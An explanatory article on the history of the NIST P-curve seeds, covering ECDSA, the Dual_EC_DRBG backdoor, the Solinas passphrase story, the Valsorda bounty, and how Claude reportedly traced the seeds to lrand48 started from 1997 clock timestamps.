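# How Claude traced the NIST elliptic curve seeds to a pseudorandom number generator

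## What is a curve seed, and why did its origin matter?

The NIST prime curves are five elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended for government use in July 1999 and wrote into a federal standard six months later. They are called P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, after the length in bits of the prime used in each curve's arithmetic. Computers use these curves to sign data and to agree on encryption keys. NIST published each curve with a 160-bit number, the curve seed, from which anyone can recompute the curve's one free coefficient. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which did not say how it had made them.

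For more than 25 years nobody outside the agency could say either. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had traced the five numbers to an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock.

### Signatures on an elliptic curve

*The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA)*, by Johnson, Menezes and Vanstone, defines a digital signature as a number that depends on a message and on a secret that only the signer knows. The signer uses a secret private key to make signatures, and anyone can check them with the signer's public key. If a signature passes the check, the recipient knows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Vanstone proposed ECDSA in 1992 as an elliptic-curve version of the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm. The American National Standards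 Institute (ANSI) accepted it in 1999 as X9.62, a standard for the banking industry, and NIST accepted it in 2000.

Each of the five curves consists of the pairs of whole numbers (x, y), both smaller than a large prime p, that satisfy

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

together with one extra point that plays the part of zero. "Mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. NIST picked primes of a special shape that makes the arithmetic fast, and the −3 is there for speed as well. That leaves b, and Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, a plain-language account by a consulting mathematician, locates the whole suspicion there: for nearly every b the curve should be secure, but in principle somebody could engineer one that is not.

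A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third, so a point G has multiples 2G, 3G and so on. The standard specifies one such G for each curve, called the base point. A private key is a whole number d, and the matching public key is the point dG. Computing dG from d is quick even when d has 77 digits, because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred steps. Recovering d from dG is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a fast way to solve it for an ordinary curve on a conventional computer.

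The time an attack takes depends on the number of points on the curve, called its order and written n. A theorem of Hasse puts n within 2√p of p + 1, so P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ points. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) explains that the best general attack takes about √n steps when n is prime. For P-256 that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to carry out. If n were a product of small primes, an attacker could split the problem into small parts and solve each separately. All five NIST prime curves have prime order to prevent this. Prime order also makes every point except zero equally suitable as a base point, and NIST told users they could generate their own base points.

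To sign with ECDSA, the signer hashes the message to a number e, picks a fresh secret number k, takes r from the x-coordinate of kG, and computes s = (e + dr)/k, dividing mod n. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier adds e/s times the base point to r/s times the public key. If the signature is genuine, the sum is kG, whose x-coordinate matches r. The verifier never learns d or k. But anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem on the curve could compute d from the public key and sign as its owner.

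### Why the committee wanted a seed

In 1990 researchers found a class of weak curves, the supersingular curves, on which the discrete logarithm problem can be turned into an easier one. In 1997 the public learned of a second class, the curves whose order n equals p, on which the problem is very easy. Both classes are rare, and a simple check catches them. But standards committees were drafting their rules for elliptic curves when the second class became known, and their members wondered what other weaknesses might be found.

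According to Koblitz and Menezes, the ANSI committee decided to address this by including randomly generated curves. For a given 256-bit prime there are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves, and one chosen at random is unlikely to belong to a special class that nobody has noticed yet. But checking that a random curve is safe requires counting its points, which was a very difficult computation in 1997. An NSA representative on the committee offered to supply suitable curves.

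The committee wanted random curves but was about to get them from an intelligence agency. The hash procedure was its safeguard against the agency supplying special curves instead.

### From curve seed to curve

The procedure in ANSI X9.62 uses SHA-1, a hash function: a fixed scrambling routine that turns any input into 160 bits which look random. NIST reproduced the steps in FIPS 186-2, the federal standard that appeared in January 2000 over the names of the Secretary of Commerce and NIST's director, Daley and Kammer (2000), as *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. For a 256-bit prime they come to this:

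1. Choose an arbitrary 160-bit string s. This is the curve seed.
2. Hash s with SHA-1, then hash s + 1. Join the last 95 bits of the first output to all 160 bits of the second, and read the result as a number c.
3. Find a b for which b²c = −27 (mod p). For about half of all curve seeds there is none; in that case go back to step 1.
4. Count the points on the curve that b defines. If the order is unsuitable, go back to step 1.

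The second hash is there only because one SHA-1 output is too short for a 256-bit curve. P-521 needs four.

"Unsuitable" covers the two known weak classes, but those almost never come up, and nearly all the rejections happen because n is not prime. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) counted the points on a million curves over the P-224 prime and found a prime order in 0.37 per cent of them, or about one in 270. Half of all seeds also fail at step 3, so a person following the recipe at that size should expect to discard over 500 curve seeds for each one kept.

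The curve seed of P-256, in hexadecimal, is

C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90

Steps 2 and 3 turn the seed into a c that begins 7EFBA166 and a b that begins 5AC635D8. Anyone with a computer can repeat the two hashes and confirm in a fraction of a second that b²c leaves the right remainder. But nobody could repeat step 1, choosing an "arbitrary" string, because the standard doesn't describe how to choose one or how the NSA chose this one.

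### What "verifiably random" guarantees

ANSI X9.62 describes this as selecting a curve "verifiably at random". NIST's own word was "pseudo-random", which promises less.

The check shows that an agency could not have started with one particular weak curve and found a curve seed to match it, because there is no known way to work back from a chosen SHA-1 output to an input that produces it. In all likelihood no matching curve seed would even exist, since there are only 2¹⁶⁰ curve seeds for some 2²⁵⁷ curves. By contrast, Bernstein and colleagues cite the curves that French and Chinese government agencies published around 2010 as examples of standards with no seed and no other justification. Whoever picked those curves could have picked any that passed the public tests.

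But the check covers only the hashing. It cannot show that s was random, or that s was the first string to give an acceptable curve. Suppose somebody secretly knows of a weakness that affects one acceptable curve in a million. That person can run the procedure with fresh strings, test each acceptable curve until one has the weakness, and publish its curve seed, which will pass every later check.

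Bernstein and colleagues, whose paper takes the form of mock advice to a saboteur, carried out such a search. For a weakness they substituted a harmless pattern, a b whose first eight hexadecimal digits are BADA55EC, which turns up once in 2³² tries. With the P-256 prime the search took seven hours on 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second. That is roughly 2⁴⁷ hashes in all, a large number for a person and a small one for an agency. (The gap between 2³² and 2⁴⁷ arises because the curve had to be a good one as well as carry the pattern. Only about one curve in 2⁸ has prime order, and the team also demanded an extra security property, which the NIST curves need not have and which made good curves rarer by a further factor of about 2⁷.)

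There are reasons to discount the experiment somewhat. The team wrote its own version of the procedure, which replaced SHA-1 with a newer hash function and set b directly equal to the hash, so the graphics cards didn't have to compute square roots. A real saboteur would also have had to test curves for the actual weakness and count points on 1997 computers. Team member Daniel Bernstein had designed a competing curve, Curve25519. The logic of the attack is still sound, but the attack requires a class of weak curves that is large enough to hit by trial and error and still unknown to everyone else. Koblitz and Menezes find it highly implausible that such a class exists.

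The NSA could have closed the gap by leaving itself no choice in step 1, for instance by taking s from the digits of π. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", after the conjuror's gesture. The cryptographer Michael Scott complained in 1999 that the NSA's strings had no explanation, and asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" A German consortium, Brainpool, later built its curves from the digits of π and e. Such an origin is reassuring only to the extent that the person choosing had few others to pick from, and there are many respectable constants and many ways to feed them to a hash function. Bernstein and colleagues, for example, started from the cosine of 1 and produced a curve with their chosen pattern.

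### Publication and use

NSA mathematicians generated the curves around 1997. *Recommended Elliptic Curves for Federal Government Use* (1999), where NIST first recommended them, labels each curve seed s and describes it as a "160-bit input seed", but doesn't say where it came from. FIPS 186-2 adopted the same fifteen curves. Five are the prime curves. Another five, with names like B-163 and B-233, are binary curves, whose arithmetic works on strings of bits instead of remainders. These also have curve seeds, though hardly anyone uses the curves now. The last five are special binary curves chosen for speed, and they have no curve seeds because they involve no random choice.

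The prime curves came into wide use. In 2005 the NSA put P-256 and P-384 into Suite B, its list of algorithms for protecting US government communications up to Top Secret. It dropped P-256 ten years later but kept P-384. When the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the origin of the curve seeds in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), he noted that much of the web depends on the same two curves, because they underlie the ECDSA certificates many websites use to prove their identity. NIST has revised the signature standard several times since 2000, and its later list of curves for government use, *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023), builds on the earlier recommendations. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem on any elliptic curve, and Valsorda remarks in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been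 Claimed* (2026) that the seeds' origin was found just as the curves are due to be replaced by signatures that resist such machines.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

Concern about the curve seeds grew sharply after 2013 because of another NSA contribution to NIST's standards, Dual_EC_DRBG. It is a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value into a long, repeatable sequence of random-looking numbers. Security software needs such numbers for its secret keys. NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 along with several much faster generators.

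Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a curve such as P-256. The generator keeps a secret number, its internal state. At each step it multiplies P by the state to get the next state, and multiplies Q by the state to get the output, from which it drops 16 bits. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, that person can take one block of output, try all possible values of the missing bits to recover the multiple of Q, and multiply it by d to get the generator's next state. They can then predict everything the generator will produce afterwards. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues replaced the official points with their own in real software and recovered encrypted web traffic, in the easiest case within seconds.

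NIST's standard gave no source for P and Q. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had given the generator a backdoor, a deliberate weakness known only to whoever put it there. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products.

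After that, the unexplained curve seeds, which came from the same agency but appeared in another elliptic-curve standard, looked more suspicious. Bernstein wrote to Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had worked on the curves, to ask about the seeds. Solinas recalled hashing a humorous English sentence that he could no longer reproduce.

Exploiting the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG requires a secret number, so Russian or Chinese cryptographers who knew everything else about the design would still have been shut out. A weak curve, however, would be weak for anyone who discovered the weakness, and the NSA was recommending these curves for American secrets. Valsorda goes further and calls the Dual_EC_DRBG precedent reassuring, because the generator's flaw was obvious almost at once and the agency had to pay to get it into use. That seems generous, since a clumsy backdoor that came to light is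 poor evidence about the skill behind any that did not, and the affair had at least shown that the agency would tamper with a public standard.

### Two things called "seed"

The word "seed" has two meanings in the story of the NIST curves. A curve seed is the published 160-bit string that SHA-1 turns into a coefficient. Programmers also use "seed" for the starting value of a pseudorandom number generator, which determines the generator's first internal state and therefore the whole sequence of numbers it produces.

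Programs that need a different pseudorandom sequence on every run have long taken the starting value from the computer's clock, usually as a Unix timestamp. This is the number of seconds since the beginning of 1 January 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). For example, 871696354 stands for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. A timestamp is a bad starting value for making a secret key, because an attacker who knows roughly when the program ran can try every second in that period. Guessing a curve seed does no harm, because the seed is public. Each of the NSA's 160-bit curve seeds turned out to be the output of a generator started from a nine-digit timestamp.

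## Where did people think the seeds came from before October 2026?

Before October 2026, most people who knew the subject believed that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the curve seeds by hashing a joke about his own pay. This belief, the passphrase account, started with Solinas himself. It was wrong, and for about a decade it led the few people who looked for the seeds' origin to search for a sentence unrelated to the seeds.

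### What Solinas remembered

Solinas put his recollection in writing in a short email exchange with Daniel Bernstein, which Bernstein and Lange (2024) printed as an appendix to *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*. Solinas wrote first, in July 2014, under the subject line "Greetings from evil Jerry". He had enjoyed a new paper by Bernstein, probably an early version of the one that gives the name Jerry to the authority that picks everybody's curves. In September Bernstein asked him where the seeds for P-256 and the other curves had come from.

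Solinas replied on 16 September 2014 that he and his colleagues had made all the seeds by hashing a humorous message, he thought with SHA-1. He said they could not remember the exact message or how they had hashed it. He regretted this because the details would have let them prove their innocence.

Nine months later, in June 2015, Bernstein offered time on a computer cluster to search for the right message. Somebody called Kevin had already told him that it was something like "Jerry will get a raise", and Bernstein asked for examples of similar messages. He also wanted to know how the NSA had got a new seed whenever one failed to give a usable curve. It might have added a counter to the message or hashed the hash again.

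Solinas believed there had been a counter. He said the message might have been something like "Bob and Jerry rule" or "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code and didn't remember the details either. They had also failed to find any archives from the time, and Solinas said they "really didn't think it would ever matter".

That is thin evidence. Solinas was recalling what a program written by someone else had done 17 years earlier, and only Solinas reports that Reiter could not remember. Bernstein and Lange report no result from the cluster.

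### Weis's inquiry

In August 2019 Steve Weis, a security engineer who later worked on the seeds at Anthropic, filed a freedom-of-information request with NIST, which is public as *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* (Weis, 2019). He asked for any email, memorandum, presentation or report that justified the constants behind the prime curves, and suggested that Solinas might have been involved. NIST replied on 23 September that it had no such documents. Weis appealed, asking whether NIST meant that it had no record of how it had chosen the curves in its own standard. An attorney at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, took up the appeal. In 2023 Weis still summed up NIST's answer as having no documentation about its own specifications.

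Weis told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) that he had also sent a request to the NSA, which replied once and then stopped responding. He partly blamed his own wording and thought that someone experienced with such requests might get further. By then NIST's answer also seemed less strange to him. NIST had copied the seeds of P-192 and P-256 from the ANSI standard, where they had served as examples. But the standard did not contain the seeds of the other three prime curves, so copying could not explain those.

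An online argument about the NSA led Weis to return to the question in 2023. Solinas had died early that year, so Weis began emailing people who might have known him. Alfred Menezes, who according to Weis had chaired the ANSI committee, confirmed in writing that Solinas had handed over the seeds. This didn't establish who had made them, or how.

Weis's evidence for the passphrase story was hearsay. By October 2023 he had heard it from four people, including two former NSA employees who did not want him to quote them. Another informant, who had worked on internet standards, remembered Solinas giving the phrase as something like "Jerry deserves a raise." This person said that Solinas's computer had since been replaced or upgraded, and the phrase was lost. When the controversy began, Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched.

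As far as anyone can tell, all four people who told the story were repeating what Solinas or his colleagues had said. Their agreement shows that the story had circulated inside the agency for years, but it makes it only slightly more likely that Solinas remembered correctly.

There were other reasons to find the story believable. The ANSI procedure asked only for an arbitrary string, and at least one other contributor had chosen playful ones. Several seeds in the same ANSI document contain the name of Minghua Qu, a cryptographer at the company Certicom, in ASCII, the standard numerical code for letters. The NSA's seeds looked random, and each was 160 bits long, the length of a SHA-1 output. Weis took the length as a sign that they were hashes, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed because the procedure called for a string of that length however it was produced. Weis also allowed that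 Solinas might have been rolling dice on his table, which was closer to the truth than the passphrase story.

Weis had two leads left that October. He was trying to get the Bernstein correspondence published, and he was waiting for a reply from the programmer who had written the NSA's code, presumably Reiter, whom he had located in private industry. He said he would be satisfied if someone who had been there confirmed the story under their own name, even without the sentence itself.

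### The bounty

Filippo Valsorda read what Weis had gathered and thought password crackers could help. Because SHA-1 can't be run backwards, finding the original sentence means guessing sentences, hashing them and comparing the results with a published seed. Password crackers routinely use this method, some of them as a hobby.

In October 2023 Valsorda offered $12,288 for the "pre-seeds", the inputs to the hash that had supposedly produced the seeds of the five NIST prime curves. Eleven people contributed, and he guaranteed the full sum himself. Half would go to the first person to submit at least one pre-seed and half to the first to submit all five. The prize would triple, to $36,864, if it went to a US charity. Valsorda would pay for pre-seeds found by any method, including a lucky guess, an old backup from NIST or a conversation with a retired NSA employee.

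Valsorda published the clues he had. The inputs were probably English phrases that mentioned Solinas, possibly with a second person, and probably included a counter, since each curve would have taken hundreds of attempts. He also listed ten more seeds, five from the ANSI examples and five from the binary curves, and advised people to test against those too. They carried no prize, but a match on any of them would have revealed the pattern, and checking a hash against extra targets takes very little computation.

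He gave a 99 per cent chance that the counter was below 1,175 for P-256, and the same chance that it was below 2,400 for P-521. These limits were too low. His rule of thumb assumed that about one hash in 224 would work for P-224, but the count by Bernstein and colleagues puts the figure at about one in 540. A searcher who had everything else right but stopped at his rule's limit for P-224 would have had roughly a 15 per cent chance of missing the answer.

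The offer drew attention well beyond cryptographers. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, asked for donations to enlarge the prize. It focused on the P-256 seed because developers had proposed adding support for that curve to Ethereum. It is unclear how much the drive raised, and Valsorda eventually paid the sum he had first advertised.

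Few people who tried to crack the seeds left a record. The best is *The NIST Elliptic Curve seeds, the NSA and the $12k bounty* (Evans, 2023), by Jonathan Evans, founder of a small British firm called IT Security Locksmith. Evans writes that the firm first tried its standard methods, which found nothing, and then computer-generated sentences with up to ten digits added at the end. It used AI tools to write the Python code and to compile lists of common English words, American first names and Solinas's likely colleagues at the NSA. One variation then in circulation was "Give Jerry and Laurie raises123". Laurie was a colleague who had written a paper with Solinas, whose 2015 email had named Bob instead.

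None of the hashes that Evans's firm tried matched. He didn't say how many it had tried, so the extent of the search is unknown. Five weeks after the bounty opened, he already doubted that the starting information was correct.

### Why failure settled nothing

If one character of the input changes, SHA-1 produces an output that bears no visible relation to the old one. Someone guessing the input who has the right sentence but leaves off the full stop therefore gets no hint of being close.

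Valsorda listed some of the ways a guess could be slightly wrong. The sentence might end with or without a full stop, and with or without a newline character. The counter might be in decimal digits, with or without leading zeros, or in binary, as 16 or 32 bits. Those choices alone give 16 versions of every sentence, and with about 2,500 counter values to try for each version, testing one sentence takes 40,000 hashes.

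A computer can do that quickly. The graphics cards in the Bernstein team's experiment together managed about seven billion hashes a second, enough to test 175,000 sentences a second. But there are 10¹⁵ ways to string together five words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and testing them all at that speed would take about 180 years. "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" is even longer, at six words. So a searcher has to guess a pattern, such as two names and something about money, and will miss any sentence that doesn't fit it.

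All of this also assumes that the hash function was SHA-1, which Solinas believed but was not sure of. On the podcast, Weis and Thomas Ptacek, one of the hosts, agreed that it could have been another function, and nobody knew how long the phrase was. Valsorda raised further possibilities, such as hashing the hash repeatedly or adding one to it each time. He also warned that some of the second-hand recollections might be wrong.

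So each failed attempt ruled out only the strings somebody had tried, in the formats they had used. Under the passphrase account, a sentence had been combined with a counter and hashed, but the sentence, the counter, the hash function and the way of combining them were all unspecified. No feasible search could have disproved that.

Ptacek had said that anybody who couldn't crack the hash from such a set of clues was not a good password cracker, but three years went by without a winner. How strongly this suggested that the clues were bad depended on how many capable people had tried and how hard, and the searchers published too little for anyone to tell.

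People who suspected a backdoor could take the silence as support for their view. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) relayed a comment that a true conspiracist would be certain nobody was going to find a string. The comment also predicted that finding one would be a devastating blow to the backdoor theory. A find would have weakened the theory without quite disproving it, since an agency that wanted a weak curve could have tried millions of jokes until one produced it. Valsorda had conceded when he announced the bounty that even an English source would not be a complete guarantee.

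### How the account fared

The generator that Claude identified took its starting values from clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998, so the passphrase account had the period right. But nobody had hashed a message to make the seeds, and there was no counter, because the generator supplied another 20 bytes whenever a candidate failed. The bounty was for the hash inputs, which had never existed, but Valsorda paid it in full.

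Nobody appears to have published an explanation for the difference between what Solinas remembered and what the NSA did. Valsorda says only that anyone can misremember. Anthropic says the passphrase account was "the best story" available before its own finding. The Internet Security Research Group, the charity that received the prize money, gives a version that avoids the conflict. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) writes that two NSA engineers generated the seeds and that years later nobody could remember exactly how.

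The story seems unlikely to have been a deliberate invention, because the true answer, which anyone could have checked, would have served the NSA better. An honest mistake is more plausible. The ANSI procedure hashes every seed with SHA-1, and Solinas may have misremembered the step at which the hashing happened. Or he and Reiter may have planned to use a joke, and Reiter may then have written something simpler. Both explanations are guesses. Reiter wrote the code, but the only public record of what he remembered is a line in Solinas's email saying that Reiter had forgotten too.

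## How does a generator started from the clock produce the five seeds?

The program that made the curve seeds read the computer's clock once, passed the reading to an ordinary random number generator, and took bytes from the generator until 20 of them in a row gave a usable curve. Nobody has published the program, so this recipe is a reconstruction, but anyone who follows it gets all 160 bits of each published seed.

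### The generator

Programmers who work in the C language get a library of ready-made functions with it, and one family of these functions produces random-looking numbers. The family uses a linear congruential generator, which stores a single whole number as its internal state. To get the next state, the generator multiplies the current one by a constant, adds a second constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. NetBSD's *drand48(3)*, the manual page for one Unix-like operating system, gives the constants in decimal. With X for the state, the rule is

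X → (25214903917·X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

A computer can take the remainder easily by keeping only the last 48 binary digits. One strength of the constants is that they make the state pass through all 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion, before it repeats.

A program starts the generator by calling a function named srand48 with a starting value of up to 32 bits. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *drand48(3p)* page, which documents a common standard for Unix-like systems, srand48 copies the starting value into the upper 32 bits of the state. It fills the lower 16 bits with an arbitrary constant, 330E in hexadecimal or 13,070 in decimal. Moving a number up by 16 binary places multiplies it by 65,536, so a starting value T gives the state

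X = 65536·T + 13070

Each time the program asks for a number, the generator applies the rule once and returns some of the bits of the new state, starting from the left. The bits on the right are much less random. Both the multiplier and the 11 are odd, so the last bit of the state alternates between 0 and 1. The lower 16 bits never depend on the bits above them and always begin at 330E, so they go through the same sequence whatever the starting value.

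The functions lrand48 and drand48 share the same 48-bit internal state, and a call to either one moves it forward by one step. lrand48 returns the top 31 bits of the state as a whole number, while drand48 returns all 48 bits as a fraction between 0 and 1.

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), an explainer based on Anthropic's report, relates that Valsorda calls the source of the seeds drand48, while Anthropic calls it lrand48. Both functions step through the same sequence of states. The recipe uses only eight bits from each step, and a program can take the same eight bits from lrand48's whole number or drand48's fraction. Anthropic chose lrand48 because the first bit of every 32-bit word is 0 in four of the binary curves' seeds, as it would be if the function returned only 31 bits. The seeds of the prime curves have no such pattern, so they don't show which function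 the program called. Valsorda may have used the name drand48 because the manuals list the whole family under it.

### From clock reading to curve seed

As a procedure, the recipe looks like this:

1. Read the clock as a Unix timestamp T, and call srand48 with T.
2. Call the generator 20 times and keep one byte, or eight bits, from each call. The 20 bytes in order are a candidate.
3. Use the candidate as the string s in the ANSI X9.62 procedure: hash it with SHA-1, derive b, and count the points on the curve.
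4. If there is no suitable b, or the curve's order is unacceptable, go back to step 2 for the next 20 bytes.
5. If the curve passes, record the candidate as its curve seed.

The program reads the clock only in step 1. After a failure it continues from the generator's current state, so every candidate in a run follows from the one starting value. Bytes 1 to 20 form the first candidate, bytes 21 to 40 the second, and so on, with no overlap.

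The program sometimes kept running after it found a suitable curve. Valsorda's log shows that the run that produced P-192 went on to produce two more curves, which the ANSI standard printed as examples.

Step 3 took nearly all the computation. Generating a candidate takes only 20 multiplications and 20 additions. About half of all candidates then fail quickly because no b exists, but each of the others defines a curve, and the program had to determine whether that curve's order was prime. Valsorda notes that off-the-shelf software can now do these calculations in minutes, but that they were barely feasible in 1997.

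### The run that produced P-256

For P-256, the starting value was 871696354, the Unix timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. In hexadecimal it is 33F507E2. srand48 appends 330E, so the first state is 33F507E2330E, or 57,127,492,268,814 in decimal.

Before it returns anything, the generator multiplies its state by 25,214,903,917, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits, which gives a new state of 194,050,012,893,441. From this state, lrand48 would return the top 31 bits, or 1,480,484,107, while drand48 would return about 0.6894, which is 1,480,484,107 divided by 2³¹, plus a small contribution from the lower bits. The program kept only eight bits.

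If the program had started one second later, the first number from lrand48 would have been 1,203,034,177, and the candidates from then on would have been quite different.

The program made its first candidate seed from twenty calls to the generator, one byte per call, and that candidate failed. It went through 1,841 candidates, or 36,820 bytes, before it reached the one that NIST published. Bytes 36,821 through 36,840 are the seed that FIPS 186-2 prints for P-256, which begins C49D3608 and ends 819F7E90.

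The starting value 871696354 and the candidate number 1,842 are enough to reproduce the published 40-digit hexadecimal seed.

### The five starting values

Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and published its log, which is the source of these figures. The last column gives the first digits of each seed, for comparison with the standard.

| Curve | Starting value | Date and time (UTC) | Candidate number | Seed begins |
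|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 | 3045 |
| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 | BD71 |
| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 | C49D |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 | A335 |
| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 | D09E |

Each curve had its own run. The runs for P-521, P-256 and P-384 began in August 1997, within about three weeks of one another. The P-192 run came three months before them, and the P-224 run came seven months after.

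The times show when the runs began, but not how long the program took to reach the published candidate, which could have been a long time on a computer of the period. If the machine was at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and its clock was right, four of the five runs began in the evening or on a weekend. P-256's began at 9:52 on a Friday night, and P-192's on a Sunday morning. Those are sensible times to run a slow job on an idle computer, but they are also consistent with somebody working late.

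### Why a run needs so many candidates

Most candidates fail because the curve's order has to be prime, and only about one in 155 whole numbers near 2²²⁴ is prime. Curve orders are prime less often than random whole numbers, partly because about two-thirds of them are even, compared with half of whole numbers. A curve's order is even whenever some x makes x³ − 3x + b equal to zero. Other small divisors also affect the odds, and the count by Bernstein and colleagues for the P-224 prime came to only one curve in 270, or about one candidate in 540.

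Valsorda found that the program also rejected any curve whose order n was longer in binary than the prime p, a rule that is not in ANSI X9.62. He gives no reason for the rule, but storage is a likely one. A 192-bit number exactly fills six 32-bit words of memory, and a 193-bit order would have needed a seventh.

How much difference this makes depends on the prime. For P-224, p is 2²²⁴ − 2⁹⁶ + 1, which is about 2⁹⁶ below the smallest 225-bit number, 2²²⁴. By Hasse's theorem, n can lie as far as 2¹¹³ on either side of p + 1, which is more than 100,000 times that gap. So about half of all curves over this prime have an order that is one bit too long, and the expected number of candidates doubles again, to roughly 1,100. The primes for P-192, P-384 and P-521 are proportionally just as close to a power of two, so the rule rejects about half of their curves too.

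P-256 is the exception because its order is never too long. Its prime is roughly 2²²⁴ below 2²⁵⁶, and n can differ from the prime by no more than about 2¹²⁹. A P-256 run should therefore succeed about once in 600 candidates, compared with probably once in 1,000 to 2,500 for the other four curves. These are rough estimates scaled from the P-224 count to other lengths, and the small factors behave a little differently for each prime.

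Valsorda's log fits them well enough. It covers the five runs in the table and one more for a set of 239-bit ANSI examples. Up to the last published seed in each run, 21 of the 21,753 candidates, about one in 1,000, passed all the tests he could identify.

Individual runs vary widely around such an average. P-192 succeeded on its 139th candidate, and the chance of succeeding that early was perhaps one in ten. The published P-224 seed came very late, at candidate 7,026, although three earlier candidates in its run also passed the known tests. In the P-256 run, the 876th candidate would also have passed, which helps to explain why the published seed lies so far beyond 1,175, the limit that Valsorda had given the bounty hunters with 99 per cent confidence.

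### A weak generator for a public number

Linear congruential generators are meant for jobs like simulation. An engineer who wants to know how long the queues at a bank will get can simulate a million customers, using drand48 to generate their arrival times. The generator has to produce numbers quickly and spread them evenly between 0 and 1, but the numbers don't have to be hard to predict, because nobody is trying to guess them. It helps if they are repeatable, because the engineer can then rerun the simulation from the same starting value to track down a mistake.

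There were better choices even for simulation. NetBSD's manual page refers readers who want a more powerful generator to the function random. The POSIX page warns programmers to avoid the whole family wherever they have "non-trivial requirements (including safety)". The BSD Library Functions Manual's *RAND48(3)* page says that the functions are not cryptographically secure and that cryptographic programs should use arc4random instead.

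One of the two problems with using lrand48 for secrets is that its rule is so simple that someone who sees enough of the output can work out the internal state and, from it, all later output.

Starting a generator from the clock would be an unsafe way to make a private key. Suppose somebody made one the way the NSA made the curve seeds, by starting lrand48 from a timestamp and taking bytes until there were enough. An attacker who knew the month in which this happened would have about 2.6 million possible starting values, one for each second. For each value, the attacker could generate the private key, compute the matching public key, and compare it with the real one. An ordinary computer could try them all in minutes. A key length of 256 bits wouldn't help, because the program could have produced only about 2.6 million of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys in that month.

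Programmers make this mistake often enough that some tools check for it. AdaCore's *MISC.CRYPTO.TIMESEED*, from the documentation for a C code checker, describes a warning for any generator started from the system time. The opposite error, always using the same starting value, is worse. SEI's *MSC32-C. Properly seed pseudorandom number generators*, a rule in a Carnegie Mellon University coding standard, explains that after one run of such a program, an attacker can predict the numbers in every later run.

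None of this matters for a curve seed, because the seed is public. The program only needed its generator to produce different strings.

The patterns in the generator's output also don't carry over to the curves in any known way. Successive candidates are closely related because each follows from the last by simple arithmetic, but SHA-1 scrambles every candidate before it affects b.

Whether P-256 is still safe to use is a separate matter. In December 2026 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) took this to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are likely broken or significantly weaker than experts had thought. Curve25519 has no curve seed, so a weakness that affects both curves can't come from how the NSA generated its seeds.

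The weakness of lrand48 made it possible to trace the seeds. If the NSA had taken its strings from a good source of randomness, such as electrical noise in a circuit, the seeds would have worked just as well in the standard, but nobody could have worked out where they came from without a surviving record.

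## How did Claude work back from the published seeds to the clock?

Claude found the clock readings last. It first guessed what kind of software had made the seeds, then spotted a trace of that software in four of them. It then worked out the generator's internal state and ran the generator backwards until it reached a number that made sense as a date. Owen retells Anthropic's account in the most detail. The main steps appear in the same order in two shorter news reports, Antipov's *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (2026, in Russian) and Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026, in French). All three rely on Anthropic, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

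### A guess about the software

Earlier searchers, including some Anthropic employees, had looked for Solinas's sentence. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee who gave Claude the problem left out the passphrase account. Claude guessed instead that a 1990s program had taken the seeds from one of the C library's random number generators.

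That was a reasonable guess because a C programmer who wanted arbitrary bytes in 1997 had only a few ready-made functions to choose from, mainly rand, random and the lrand48 family.

The generator explanation was also much easier to test than the passphrase account. Antipov writes that Claude tried to work out what late-1990s code could have left a noticeable mathematical trace in the published values. SHA-1 leaves no such trace, but a simple generator does, because it calculates each number from the last. Someone can detect that relationship without knowing the starting value.

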